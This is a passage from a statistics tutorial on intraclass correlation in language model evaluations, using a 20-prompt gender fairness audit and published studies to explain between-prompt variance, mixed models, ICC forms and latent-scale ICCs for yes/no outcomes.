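# Intraclass correlation and between-prompt variance: how far output quality depends on the prompt, and what that means for fairness findings

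## Prompts, repeated runs and variance: the basic ideas

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance in clustered measurements that lies between clusters. It is 0 when measurements from the same cluster are no more alike than measurements from different clusters, and 1 when all the measurements within each cluster are identical. Biologists use it for repeated measurements of the same animals, where each animal is a cluster. In tests of large language models, which generate text in reply to written input, the cluster is often a prompt, meaning one distinct input. Testers send each prompt several times because the reply varies. A high ICC then means that the replies' scores depend mostly on the prompt and only a little on which reply the model happened to produce.

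The statistic also matters for fairness audits, which test whether a system treats groups of people differently. An audit can cover only a limited number of prompts, but its readers usually care about the many prompts it left out.

### An audit with 20 prompts

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot helps women and men equally well. The auditor writes 20 prompts, each with a different task, such as drafting a cover letter or explaining a clause in a lease. Every prompt includes the user's first name. The auditor sends each prompt ten times with a woman's name and ten times with a man's name, then scores the quality of every response from 0 to 10. That makes 20 × 2 × 10 = 400 scored responses.

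The two versions of each prompt differ only in the name. Young and Matthews (2026) used the same design in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, presenting each clinical case under eight patient identities (four races by two sexes) and keeping the rest of the text fixed. A name signals a demographic group only indirectly, and some names carry associations of their own. If one name stood for all women, the auditor could not separate the effect of that name from that of the group, so Young and Matthews used two names for each group in one of their studies. In the example here, each of the 20 prompts has its own pair of names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) describes other signals an auditor could use, including dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit statement of race or gender.

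A run is one response to a prompt. Repeated runs use exactly the same input, including any name in it. Kishore (2026) defines runs as independent calls under identical inputs in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters. The replies differ because a language model normally picks each piece of text at random, favouring likelier pieces. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but setting it to zero does not guarantee identical replies. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) acknowledge this about their own audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. Chance can also enter from outside the model. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) study models that use tools such as web search, and they list tool errors, time limits and inconsistent scoring among the reasons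 why two runs of the same task end differently.

In this literature, "different prompts" can mean different tasks or different wordings of the same task. Kishore's prompts are different wordings of one scoring instruction, with the same rubric and scale. The auditor's 20 prompts differ in task. A large variance between tasks may simply mean that some tasks are harder than others, whereas a large variance between wordings of one task would mean that the phrasing changes the result.

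### Three sources of variance

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the scores and is easier to picture.

If the auditor could run every prompt an unlimited number of times with each name, each prompt's average score would be free of chance variation. The cover letter might average 7.1 and the lease 5.2. The variance of these averages across prompts is the between-prompt variance. Single runs scatter around the averages. One cover letter for a woman might score 6.9 and the next, from the identical input, 7.4. The variance among runs of one prompt for one demographic group is the within-prompt variance.

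Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a model's scores into "data variance", which is the variance between questions, and "prediction variance", which is the variance between answers to the same question. The same split works when a response can only pass or fail. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, a study of programming problems, give each problem its own probability *p* that the model will solve it. The between-problem variance is the variance of *p*, and each problem contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance between runs. This contribution is largest, at 0.25, for a problem the model solves half the time, and it is zero for a problem the model always or never solves.

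Comparing demographic groups requires another variance, because the gap (the average difference in score between women and men) can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, the chatbot might write slightly better cover letters for women and explain leases slightly better to men. The prompt-by-group variance is the variance of the true gap across prompts. It can be zero even when prompts differ greatly in difficulty, as long as women's and men's scores change by the same amount from one prompt to another, and it can be large even when all prompts have the same average score.

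### The model and the values of the example

One equation holds all of this:

score = mean + gap × x + u + v × x + e

The mean and the gap are single numbers. Each of the 20 prompts has one value of u and one value of v, while e takes a new value on each of the 400 runs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| mean | average score over all prompts and both demographic groups | 6.00 |
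| gap | average score for women minus average score for men | 0.08 |
| x | demographic group | +½ for a woman's name, −½ for a man's |
| u | distance of a prompt's true average from the mean | variance σ²u = 0.90 |
| v | distance of a prompt's true gap from the average gap | variance σ²v = 0.04 |
| e | distance of one run from the true average for its prompt and demographic group | variance σ²e = 0.10 |

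The mean of 6.00 only makes the arithmetic concrete. The codes +½ and −½ are one unit apart, so the number that multiplies x is the whole difference between women and men. Zero is midway between the two groups, so u is the distance for the prompt as a whole. If the auditor had coded men as 0 and women as 1, u would describe the men's scores alone, and its variance would be 0.91 instead of 0.90.

A prompt with u = 1.00 and v = −0.10 is easy, one point above the mean, and its gap is 0.10 below the average gap. Its expected score is 6.00 + 0.04 + 1.00 − 0.05 = 6.99 for a woman's name and 6.00 − 0.04 + 1.00 + 0.05 = 7.01 for a man's name. Men do better by 0.02 on this prompt, although women do better by 0.08 on average. The true gaps in the example have a standard deviation of 0.20 around their average of 0.08, so if they follow a bell curve, about a third of all prompts favour men.

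Equations like this are mixed models, which are regressions that estimate average effects together with the variances of effects that the analyst treats as sampled. Statisticians call u a random intercept and v a random slope. The names come from a graph in which each prompt has a line running from its score for men to its score for women. Changing u moves the whole line up or down, and changing v tilts it. *The Personalization Trap* (2025), a study of how information about a user alters a model's emotional reasoning, fits a similar equation, with a random effect for each question and others that let the effects of age, gender and race vary between questions.

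The example also assumes that u, v and e each average zero and are independent, so a hard prompt is no more likely than an easy one to favour women. Because the three terms are independent, their variances add. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses the same step to break down the variance of a model's scores. In a real audit, u and v may not be independent, and mixed models can estimate a correlation between them. The auditor would also have to estimate every value in the table from the 400 scores.

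### The intraclass correlation as a ratio and as a correlation

The ICC is the between-prompt variance divided by the total variance. With only prompts and runs to consider, as in the formula that Mustahsan and colleagues use, the total is the sum of two terms:

ICC = σ²u / (σ²u + σ²e) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.90

The prompt-by-group variance changes the ICC very little. Because v is multiplied by x, which has magnitude 1/2, v adds only a quarter of its variance to the scores, or 0.04 / 4 = 0.01. The total becomes 1.01 and the ICC 0.89, so "about 0.90" is accurate enough for the example. The average gap would add even less, 0.0016, and fixed quantities are by convention left out of the ratio.

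The same number is the expected correlation between two runs of one prompt. The two runs share the prompt's u, but each has its own e. Leaving v aside, u has a variance of 0.90 and a single run's score has a variance of 1.00, so the correlation is 0.90/1.00, or 0.90. If the first run of a prompt scores well above the mean, the second very probably will too. With v included, the correlation is 0.90 for two runs with the same name and 0.88 when one run has the woman's name and the other has the man's.

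The difference between two runs of the same prompt with the same name has a standard deviation of 0.45 points on the scale. For two runs of different prompts within one demographic group, the standard deviation is 1.42 points. A score in this audit is therefore much easier to predict from the prompt than from the name, which is almost no help because the average gap between demographic groups is 0.08 points.

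### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every prompt appears with every demographic group. For example, the auditor sends the same cover letter request with a woman's name and with a man's. In a nested design, each prompt appears with only one group. For example, women's names appear only in cover letter requests and men's names only in lease requests.

The running example is crossed, and so is the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, which used 12 applicant profiles in each of three domains and put each profile under the same 40 pairs of names, giving 480 applications per domain. A nested audit with as many responses as the running example would need 40 prompts, 20 for women and 20 others for men, each run ten times. The two groups would then be like students who sat different exams. A difference in their scores could come from the prompts, and how far this distorts the gap depends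 on the between-prompt variance. A nested audit also can't show the gap for any single prompt, because no prompt has scores for both women and men.

Runs are nested within prompts in both designs, because the third run of the cover letter doesn't correspond to the third run of the lease, even though they have the same number.

### Fixed and random effects

An effect is fixed when the analyst wants to know about the particular levels in the data, and random when those levels stand for a larger population. The difference between women's and men's names is a fixed effect because the audit compares these two groups specifically. The differences between prompts are random effects if the 20 prompts stand for the many others that users might send.

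Statisticians define "fixed" and "random" effects in different ways. Gelman's *Analysis of variance* (2005) lists five definitions in use and finds them incompatible, so the same effect can be fixed under one and random under another. Gelman prefers to call an effect constant if it is the same for all clusters and varying if it may differ between them. In those terms, the audit's gap has a constant part, 0.08, and a varying part, v.

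Under the definition used here, whether to treat a factor as fixed or as a sample depends on what the analyst wants to conclude, and the same data can support either choice. Kishore's example is three language models that rate short written requests by learners of English. If those three models are themselves the measuring instrument, the analyst can treat them as fixed, but any conclusion then applies only to those three. To draw conclusions about capable language models in general, the analyst has to treat them as a sample.

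The auditor faces the same choice with prompts. If the auditor cares only about these 20, perhaps because a company's product sends exactly these 20, then the only uncertainty about the gap comes from the runs, and enough runs would remove it. If the 20 stand for a wider population, the choice of prompts adds a second uncertainty, because another auditor would have written a different 20. More runs of the same prompts cannot reduce this second uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues report their results under both readings. They call the wider reading an idealisation because they took the most recent problems from a public programming site instead of drawing at random from a defined population. The same caution applies at least as strongly to 20 prompts that an auditor made up.

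Most fairness audits aim for conclusions that hold beyond the prompts they tested. A high ICC does not by itself rule this out, because the ICC describes how much scores differ between prompts, while the finding concerns a difference between demographic groups. In the example, about nine-tenths of the variance lies between prompts, and the auditor has tried only 20 of them. That alone does not show that a difference found between women and men is specific to those 20 prompts and would change with another 20.

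## Estimating the between-prompt variance and the intraclass correlation

In the 20-prompt example, every variance was known in advance, but a real auditor must estimate the variances from the scores alone. When every prompt has the same number of runs, the auditor can work out the estimates by hand. Mixed-model software gives the same answer for such data and can also handle missing runs, demographic groups and yes/no scores.

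### A calculation by hand

Suppose a tester gives a chatbot four prompts, three times each. Each prompt sets a different task, and none contains a name. The 12 responses have an average score of 5.75.

| Prompt | Scores of the three runs | Prompt's average | Squared distance of that average from 5.75 | Sum of squared distances of the runs from the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 8 | 8.33 | 6.67 | 0.67 |
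| B | 5, 5, 6 | 5.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| C | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | 9.51 | 0.67 |
| D | 7, 7, 6 | 6.67 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Total | | | 17.19 | 2.67 |

The within-prompt mean square comes from the last column. The three distances within a prompt must add up to zero, so only two of them are free to vary. The four prompts therefore have eight degrees of freedom in total, and dividing 2.67 by 8 gives a mean square of 0.33.

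To get the between-prompt mean square, the tester multiplies the preceding column's total, 17.19, by the number of runs per prompt and divides by the number of prompts minus one. The multiplier and divisor are both 3 here, so the result is still 17.19.

The between-prompt mean square does not measure the between-prompt variance alone, because each prompt's average still contains some chance variation from its runs. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive what the two mean squares estimate when each prompt has k runs:

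between-prompt mean square ≈ k × σ²u + σ²e

within-prompt mean square ≈ σ²e

Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by k isolates the between-prompt variance:

σ²u ≈ (17.19 − 0.33) / 3 = 5.62

ICC ≈ 5.62 / (5.62 + 0.33) = 0.94

In standard deviations, the prompts' true averages differ by about 2.4 points and runs of one prompt by about 0.6.

### Why the variance of the averages is too large

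The variance of the four prompt averages, 17.19 / 3 = 5.73, overestimates the between-prompt variance by the within-prompt variance divided by the number of runs, 0.33 / 3 = 0.11. Each average comes from only three runs, so it differs from the prompt's true average by a random amount, and these errors spread the averages out further.

In this example the shortcut barely changes the ICC, giving 0.945 instead of 0.944. The error is much larger when runs are few and the true ICC is low. If the true between-prompt variance is 0.10 and the within-prompt variance is 0.90, the true ICC is 0.10. With two runs per prompt, the expected variance of the averages is 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55, and the shortcut gives an ICC of about 0.38. With 64 runs per prompt, it gives 0.11. If the ICC falls steadily as the tester adds runs, that is a reason to check the formula.

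Published studies of language models differ in whether they correct the between-cluster variance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which compares configurations of AI agents, corrects it, while Mustahsan and colleagues use the uncorrected variance of the task averages. The agent study also warns against pooling scores from several tasks when the clusters of interest are configurations, because differences between the tasks' averages would count as differences between configurations. The pooled ICC would then be higher than the ICC for any single task.

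### A confidence interval for the ICC

Four prompts are very few, and a confidence interval shows how much that matters. The usual interval starts from the ratio of the two mean squares, F = 17.19 / 0.33, which is 51.6 before rounding. The ICC depends only on this ratio and the number of runs:

ICC = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

If the prompts' true averages and the runs both follow bell curves, statistical tables show how far F is likely to fall from its expected size. For 3 and 8 degrees of freedom, dividing F by 5.42 gives the lower 95% limit, 9.5, and multiplying F by 14.54 gives the upper limit, 750. Putting these limits into the formula gives a 95% interval for the ICC from 0.74 to 0.996.

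The interval looks narrower than it is, because an ICC cannot exceed 1. At the lower limit, the between-prompt variance is about 3 times the within-prompt variance, and at the upper limit about 250 times. The tester knows that quality varies far more between prompts than between runs of the same prompt, but cannot say with any precision how much more.

The interval is wide mainly because there are only four prompts, which give three degrees of freedom for the between-prompt variance however many runs there are. With the same two variances and unlimited runs, the interval would still extend from 0.84 to 0.996. It would narrow to about 0.89 to 0.98 with 20 prompts, three runs of each, and the same F.

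The bootstrap is an alternative that doesn't assume normal distributions. The analyst draws many new samples of prompts from the original ones, with replacement, and recalculates the ICC each time. The bootstrap can't make up for a shortage of prompts either. Four prompts allow only 35 different samples of four, and some of those contain the same prompt four times, which leaves the ICC undefined.

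### Fitting a mixed model

The hand calculation becomes awkward when some runs are missing or when the prompts appear with several demographic groups. Analysts then usually fit a mixed model. Many use lme4, a package for the statistical language R, which Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, describe in detail. For the four prompts, the formula is:

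`score ~ 1 + (1 | prompt)`

The first 1 stands for the overall mean. The part in brackets gives each prompt its own random intercept, the u in the earlier equation. The software adds the residual e automatically.

The default estimation method is restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the values that make the observed scores most probable, but it treats the estimated mean as the true mean. The scores always lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so its variance estimates tend to be too small. For the four prompts, ordinary maximum likelihood gives a between-prompt variance of 4.19. REML accounts for the mean being estimated and gives 5.62, the same as the hand calculation.

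The two methods agree whenever every prompt has the same number of runs and the hand calculation gives no negative variance. Kishore found that their estimates matched to three decimals in a simulated set of 7,200 ratings. Randomly deleting 3% of the ratings, to imitate replies that a program cannot read, changed each REML variance by at most 0.001.

A single statistical model can also include more than one kind of cluster. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses REML to fit a model to 29,140 scores, with a random intercept for each participant and another for each question. It reports one ICC for participants and another for questions.

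For the 20-prompt audit, the formula also needs the demographic group, x, coded as before. There are two main choices:

`score ~ x + (1 | prompt)`

`score ~ x + (1 + x | prompt)`

Both estimate the average gap. Only the second has a random slope, so only the second estimates the prompt-by-group variance.

If the auditor leaves the slope out, most of the variance it would have captured ends up in the residual. In the example, differences in the gap add only 0.01 to the variance of the scores, so the residual rises from 0.10 to 0.11. The ICC hardly changes, so the auditor could not tell from it that the slope is missing.

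The residual of a model without interaction terms includes more than the differences between repeated runs. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) makes this point about its own analysis, which has random intercepts for brand, language, model provider and prompt but no interactions between them. If a language's effect differs from brand to brand, that variation also goes into the residual.

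By default, lme4 also estimates a correlation between intercepts and slopes. Writing `(x || prompt)` sets it to zero, which makes the model easier to fit. Bates and colleagues caution that the result then depends on where the zero point of x is. In the example, u and v are independent when the codes are +½ and −½. With codes of 0 for men and 1 for women, the correlation between intercept and slope is −0.10, so forcing it to zero would be slightly wrong, even though the data are the same.

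### The ICC before and after fixed effects

Adding fixed effects can change the ICC a lot, because they account for variance that would otherwise count as random. Suppose half of the 20 prompts ask for a piece of writing and half ask a legal question, and the writing prompts score 1.6 points higher on average. The average for each task type is 0.8 points from the overall mean, so task type accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the between-prompt variance of 0.90. If the auditor adds task type to the model as a fixed effect, the between-prompt variance falls to 0.26 and the ICC (ignoring the small prompt-by-group term) drops from 0.90 to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.10) = 0.72.

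Both figures are correct. The correlation between two runs of one prompt is 0.90 across prompts of every kind and 0.72 among prompts of the same kind. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, call the second figure an adjusted ICC because the ratio excludes the variance due to fixed effects. Including that variance only in the denominator gives a third figure, 0.26 / 1.00 = 0.26. Anyone reporting an ICC should therefore name the fixed effects in the model and state whether the denominator includes their variance.

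Adding fixed effects to a model can lower or raise the ICC. Nakagawa and colleagues simulated data on beetles living in containers, with the container as one of the clusters. When they added sex, diet and habitat to their models, the container ICC for parasite counts fell from 0.61 to 0.39. The container ICC for the time beetles took to explore an arena rose from 0.17 to 0.42, because in that model the fixed effects removed much more of the variance within containers than between them.

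In a crossed audit, the demographic group varies within each prompt, so adding it to the model can reduce only the variance within prompts. In a nested audit, it reduces the variance between prompts instead. The gap of 0.08 points in the example is too small for either change to be visible.

### Which form of ICC fits repeated runs

Statistical software often offers several ICC formulas. Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss published six in 1979, and Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong extended the list to ten in 1996. Much of the confusion over these formulas comes from their vocabulary. *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* points out that the literature describes them in terms of raters, which is hard to translate to measurements repeated over time. The rater terms are just as hard to translate to repeated runs of a prompt.

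For runs, the choice of ICC form depends on whether the third run of one prompt has anything in common with the third run of another. Usually it doesn't, so the tester could shuffle the three scores of prompt A without losing any information. Statisticians call such runs exchangeable. The one-way form, ICC(1), fits this case and is the one used in the hand calculation.

If a tester sends every prompt once a day on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the company updates the chatbot on Tuesday night, the runs are not exchangeable, because all of Wednesday's scores may shift together. Two-way forms of the ICC treat the day as a second factor. The agreement form, ICC(A,1), counts a shared shift as error, while the consistency form, ICC(C,1), ignores it.

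The last column of the following table shows what happens to the four-prompt example if every score in the third run is one point higher.

| McGraw and Wong's name | Shrout and Fleiss's name | Treatment of a shift shared by all prompts in one run | Original scores | Third run one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1) | ICC(1,1) | assumes there is none | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| ICC(A,1) | ICC(2,1) | counts it as error | 0.94 | 0.89 |
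| ICC(C,1) | ICC(3,1) | ignores it | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three. If they nearly agree, there is little sign of a shared shift, and ICC(1) is appropriate. If the consistency form is clearly higher than the agreement form, a shift is likely, and ICC(1) no longer estimates either of the other two quantities correctly. They add an F test for the shift, but it has little power with few prompts. In the example, its p-value is 0.125 even though the whole third run moved by a full point.

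*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on engineering tasks, uses the consistency form, which excludes shifts between complete runs of the benchmark. That suits a study of whether tasks keep their relative difficulty from one run to the next. An auditor who wants to know how far a user's result depends on chance would want to include those shifts.

All three forms in the table describe a single run. The "average" forms describe the mean of several runs and are higher when the ICC lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the ICC for the mean of three runs is 0.98. Reporting 0.98 without naming the form may lead readers to think single replies are more predictable than they are.

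### Agreement between raters is a different quantity

Many papers on language models report an ICC that measures how well several raters agree when scoring the same outputs, and it does not involve repeated runs. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) compare language models with clinical experts as judges of replies to people seeking mental health support. They average each responding model's scores over 1,000 conversations, then calculate the consistency and agreement forms of the ICC across the judges. The clusters are the models that wrote the replies, and the judges take the place of runs.

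The consistency and agreement forms are both useful there. If a judge scores every reply one point higher than the clinicians do, it still ranks the replies in the same order as they do, so the consistency form stays high while the agreement form falls. Badawi and colleagues found that the language models scored too generously overall. With only nine responding models in each calculation, some of their bootstrap intervals were nearly 0.8 wide.

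In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) also use the ICC to measure agreement between a language model and human raters. Their clusters are individual texts, and they aim to estimate the agreement after people have scored only 5 to 50 of them.

High agreement between raters doesn't show whether the chatbot would write an equally good reply to the same prompt again, because the raters all read the same reply. Scoring still affects the ICC for runs. If a judge would give the same text a 6 one day and a 7 the next, that inconsistency adds to the within-prompt variance and lowers the ICC. If a judge is always harsh on legal answers, that adds to the differences between prompts and may raise the ICC.

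### Yes/no outcomes and the latent scale

When a response can only be right or wrong, analysts usually fit a logistic mixed model, which gives each prompt a random intercept on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a correct answer are the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The model has no residual variance to estimate, because the probability of a correct answer alone determines how much the answers vary.

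To form an ICC anyway, statisticians imagine a continuous score behind each answer, which counts as correct when the score passes a threshold. This hidden score is called latent. In a logistic model its residual follows a logistic distribution, which has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. So:

latent-scale ICC = σ²u / (σ²u + 3.29)

Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) provide a case to work through in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?* They wrote 26 yes/no questions from a guideline on treating damaged teeth while keeping the tissue inside alive. Two operators put each question to four language models three times a day for three days, with and without the instruction "You are an experienced endodontist." This produced 3,744 responses. The questions differ in content, so they are different tasks rather than different wordings of one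 task.

Their logistic model has fixed effects for the language model, the instruction, the day and the time of day, and a random intercept for each question. The variance of that intercept was 6.698. They did not report an ICC, but the variance implies one:

6.698 / (6.698 + 3.290) = 0.67

About two-thirds of the latent variance left after the fixed effects therefore lies between questions. This share is high even though the models' accuracy ranged from 91% to 97%. The errors were concentrated in a minority of the questions.

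*LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* (Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues, 2026) reports latent-scale ICCs directly. Three language models scored 101 health messages from 1 to 5 on five aspects of quality, and the researchers compared these scores with those of human experts. A logistic model for ordered categories uses the same residual variance of 3.29. The random-intercept variance was 0.616 for the message and 0.163 for the language model that had written it. The total variance is therefore 0.616 + 0.163 + 3.290 = 4.069, and the ICCs are 0.616 / 4.069 = 0.151 for the message and 0.163 / 4.069 = 0.040 for the language model that had written it.

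Two ratings of the same message share both the message and its writer, so their expected latent correlation is the sum, 0.19. The residual also contains disagreements between judges about particular messages and differences between the five aspects of one message, so the low correlation does not mean that the judging models contradicted themselves between runs. When Di Pumpo and colleagues repeated the scoring ten times with each model, another measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.68 and 0.84.

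### The ICC on the probability scale

An analyst can also score right and wrong answers as 1 and 0, as Mustahsan and colleagues do, and apply the hand method to those scores. The result estimates the variance of the prompts' probabilities of success divided by the total variance of the scores. If the average probability of success is m, the total variance is m(1 − m).

The ICC on the probability scale can be far from the latent-scale ICC. The dental study's question variance was 6.698. If question effects are normally distributed on the log-odds scale and average accuracy is 94%, the probabilities of success have a variance of about 0.019 across questions. The total variance is 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.056, so the ICC on the probability scale is about 0.34, half the latent-scale value of 0.67. With the same question variance and an average accuracy of 50%, it would be 0.49. The latent-scale ICC would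 be 0.67 at either accuracy because its residual variance is fixed at 3.29.

Nakagawa and colleagues give a quick approximation that replaces 3.29 with 1 / (m(1 − m)). That expression is never less than 4, so the approximation is always lower than the latent ICC. For the dental study, at 94% accuracy, it gives 0.27, a rather poor match for 0.34, because it works less well when questions differ so much.

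Both scales are valid. The probability scale is closer to what a user experiences, since it gives the correlation between two actual right-or-wrong answers to the same question, while the latent scale is less affected by how easy the test is overall. But an ICC of 0.67 from a logistic model and an ICC of 0.34 from 0/1 scores may describe the same data, so comparing studies requires first checking which scale each one used.

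Some scores are partly yes/no and partly continuous. For example, an agent may fail outright and score zero, or succeed and earn anything up to 100. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* handles such scores in two parts, one for whether a run succeeds and one for the scores of successful runs.

### Signs of a bad fit

The between-prompt variance can come out negative when calculated by hand, if the prompt averages differ less than the variation between runs would predict. Liljequist and colleagues regard a negative ICC as an unlucky estimate, most likely with a small sample. The lme4 package does not allow negative variances, so it reports zero and warns of a "singular" fit, which Güngör Us and colleagues checked for in their model. An estimate of zero is weak evidence that prompts do not differ. With four prompts of three runs each and a true ICC of 0.10, the estimate would be zero or negative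 about 45% of the time. The prompt-by-group variance can also be estimated as zero, which may wrongly suggest that the gap is identical on every prompt.

The software searches for the best values step by step and warns of a failure to converge if it cannot confirm that it has found them. The estimates may still be sound, but the analyst should check them with another search method or a simpler model. Nakagawa and colleagues found that results from different packages agreed less often for logistic and similar models than for ordinary mixed models, and they advise fitting such models in more than one package.

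With one run per prompt, the within-prompt variance has no degrees of freedom, and no method can separate a hard prompt from an unlucky reply. A crossed audit that runs each prompt once with each name can estimate differences between prompts, but it cannot separate the prompt-by-group variance from the variance between runs. In the 20-prompt example, the residual variance would be about 0.12, with 0.10 from runs and 0.02 from differences in the gap across prompts, but we could not estimate that split from the 40 scores.

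**Fewer than about five prompts.** The software will estimate the between-prompt variance from three or four prompts without warning, but the estimate is barely usable, as the interval in the hand calculation showed. Kishore's interval for the variance between four wordings of a scoring instruction was wider still, from 0.016 to 0.996. An analyst with so few prompts can treat them as fixed and limit the conclusions to those prompts.

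## What a high or low intraclass correlation says

An ICC of 0.90 can come from large or small differences between prompts. In the 20-prompt audit, the prompts' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.95 points, and runs of one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.32. A second chatbot with standard deviations of 0.095 and 0.032 would also have an ICC of 0.90, even though its best and worst prompts would differ by a fraction of a point that no user would notice.

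Because the ICC is a ratio, it can rise for two different reasons. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* gives the example of brain scans, where researchers can raise the ICC by measuring more precisely or by choosing participants who differ more in age, although the second change doesn't improve the scanner.

### Four ways to raise the ratio

Suppose the auditor in the earlier example of writing and legal prompts keeps only the ten writing prompts, whose ICC is 0.72. Every change in the following table raises that ICC, even with the chatbot's expected score on each existing prompt held fixed.

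| Change | Between-prompt variance | Variance between runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Lower the temperature until the runs have a fifth of their former variance | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Replace the prompts with a mix of easier and harder ones | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Add ten legal prompts that score 1.6 points lower on average | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average three runs of each prompt before calculating | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

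Lowering the temperature shrinks the variance between runs. If the model becomes fully deterministic, that variance is zero and the ICC is exactly 1, even if the prompts differ only slightly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models that mark essays, compared repeated marks at temperatures of 0.7 and 0. The higher temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated marks, depending on the model, but changed the average mark by at most 9 points in 1,000. The consistency of these models therefore depended largely on the temperature the researchers chose.

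Setting the temperature to zero does not always raise the ICC to 1. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeatedly asked two language models which of two replies was better. At the default temperature, about 14% of the verdicts went against the model's majority verdict on the same pair. At zero, the share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Mixing easy and hard prompts increases the between-prompt variance without changing the model. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) shows how large this effect can be for KR-20, the "average" form of the ICC for a set of yes/no items. Zhu simulated a judge that checks short answers against a list of ten points and gets 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.01 when the answers were all about equally complete and 0.68 when they ranged widely, with the same error rate. Zhu also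 found a KR-20 of 0.522 for a real judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.523 for the correct verdicts on the same answers, so a judge that made no mistakes would have scored almost the same.

Pooling inflates the ICC in the same way, except that the extra variance comes from the difference between two averages. The mixed set's ICC of 0.90 doesn't describe the writing prompts or the legal prompts alone. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, which groups scores by AI agent configuration, avoids this inflation by subtracting each task's average score before pooling. Its three pooled tasks had ICCs of 0.33, 0.46 and 0.48, and the pooled ICC was 0.39.

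Averaging runs before the calculation gives the "average" form of the ICC. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much higher it is for the mean of n runs:

ICC of the mean = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

In the agent study, the pooled ICC is 0.39 for a single run and 0.76 for the mean of five runs. The larger figure applies when a researcher compares five-run averages.

An ICC can be low for equally uninteresting reasons. On the agent study's astronomy quiz, the ICC among runs that made a genuine attempt was only 0.07. Almost every run used the same weak specialist program to answer the questions, so the configurations barely differed in score. At that ICC, a reliability of 0.8 would require 54 runs of each configuration.

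### Reporting the variances in score units

Because many things affect the ICC, anyone reporting it should also give the two variances or, better, the two standard deviations, which are in the same units as the scores. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the average score, both variances and the ICC together, and their results on programming problems show why.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher ICC than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the study (0.83 versus 0.66) because its results varied more between problems. The variance between problems was 0.209 for Claude and 0.077 for Gemini, while the variance between runs was nearly the same, at 0.042 and 0.039. Gemini passed on 87% of its runs and Claude on 53%. When a model solves nearly every problem, its pass rate can't vary much between problems, so its ICC tends to be lower even if its answers are just as repeatable.

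Qwen-Turbo had the highest ICC, 0.95, even though it passed only 35% of its runs, because it failed the same problems very consistently. The ICC also depended on the choice of problems. On average, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, and Zhou and colleagues expect more variation between runs on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty.

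The ratio looks worse in Yagubyan's study of judges than it might elsewhere. Besides choosing between replies, the two models scored each reply from 1 to 10, fifty times. Here each reply is a cluster, and a run is one scoring of that reply. Differences between questions made up 55.3% of the variance and repeated scoring 44.7%. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that these scores contain nearly as much noise as signal.

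That is true of these replies, but Yagubyan had deliberately chosen pairs of good ones. They averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left the judges few differences in quality to find. The variance of repeated scores was 0.359, a standard deviation of 0.60 points. If the replies had ranged from poor to excellent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have given an ICC of 4 / (4 + 0.359) = 0.92. The noise might differ a little for such replies, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary. Still, the 0.60 points is more useful than the ICC to someone planning to use these judges on other replies. With that much noise, a single 9 is weak evidence of a better reply than a single 8.

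### Good reliability or redundant runs

A high ICC can be welcome or unwelcome, depending on what the tester is trying to find out.

A company that wants to know which tasks its chatbot handles badly needs to compare prompts. If the ICC is high, even one run of each prompt will rank them in roughly the right order. Psychologists and doctors mean the same thing by "good reliability". Their clusters are usually people, and they want a test that ranks people in the same order each time.

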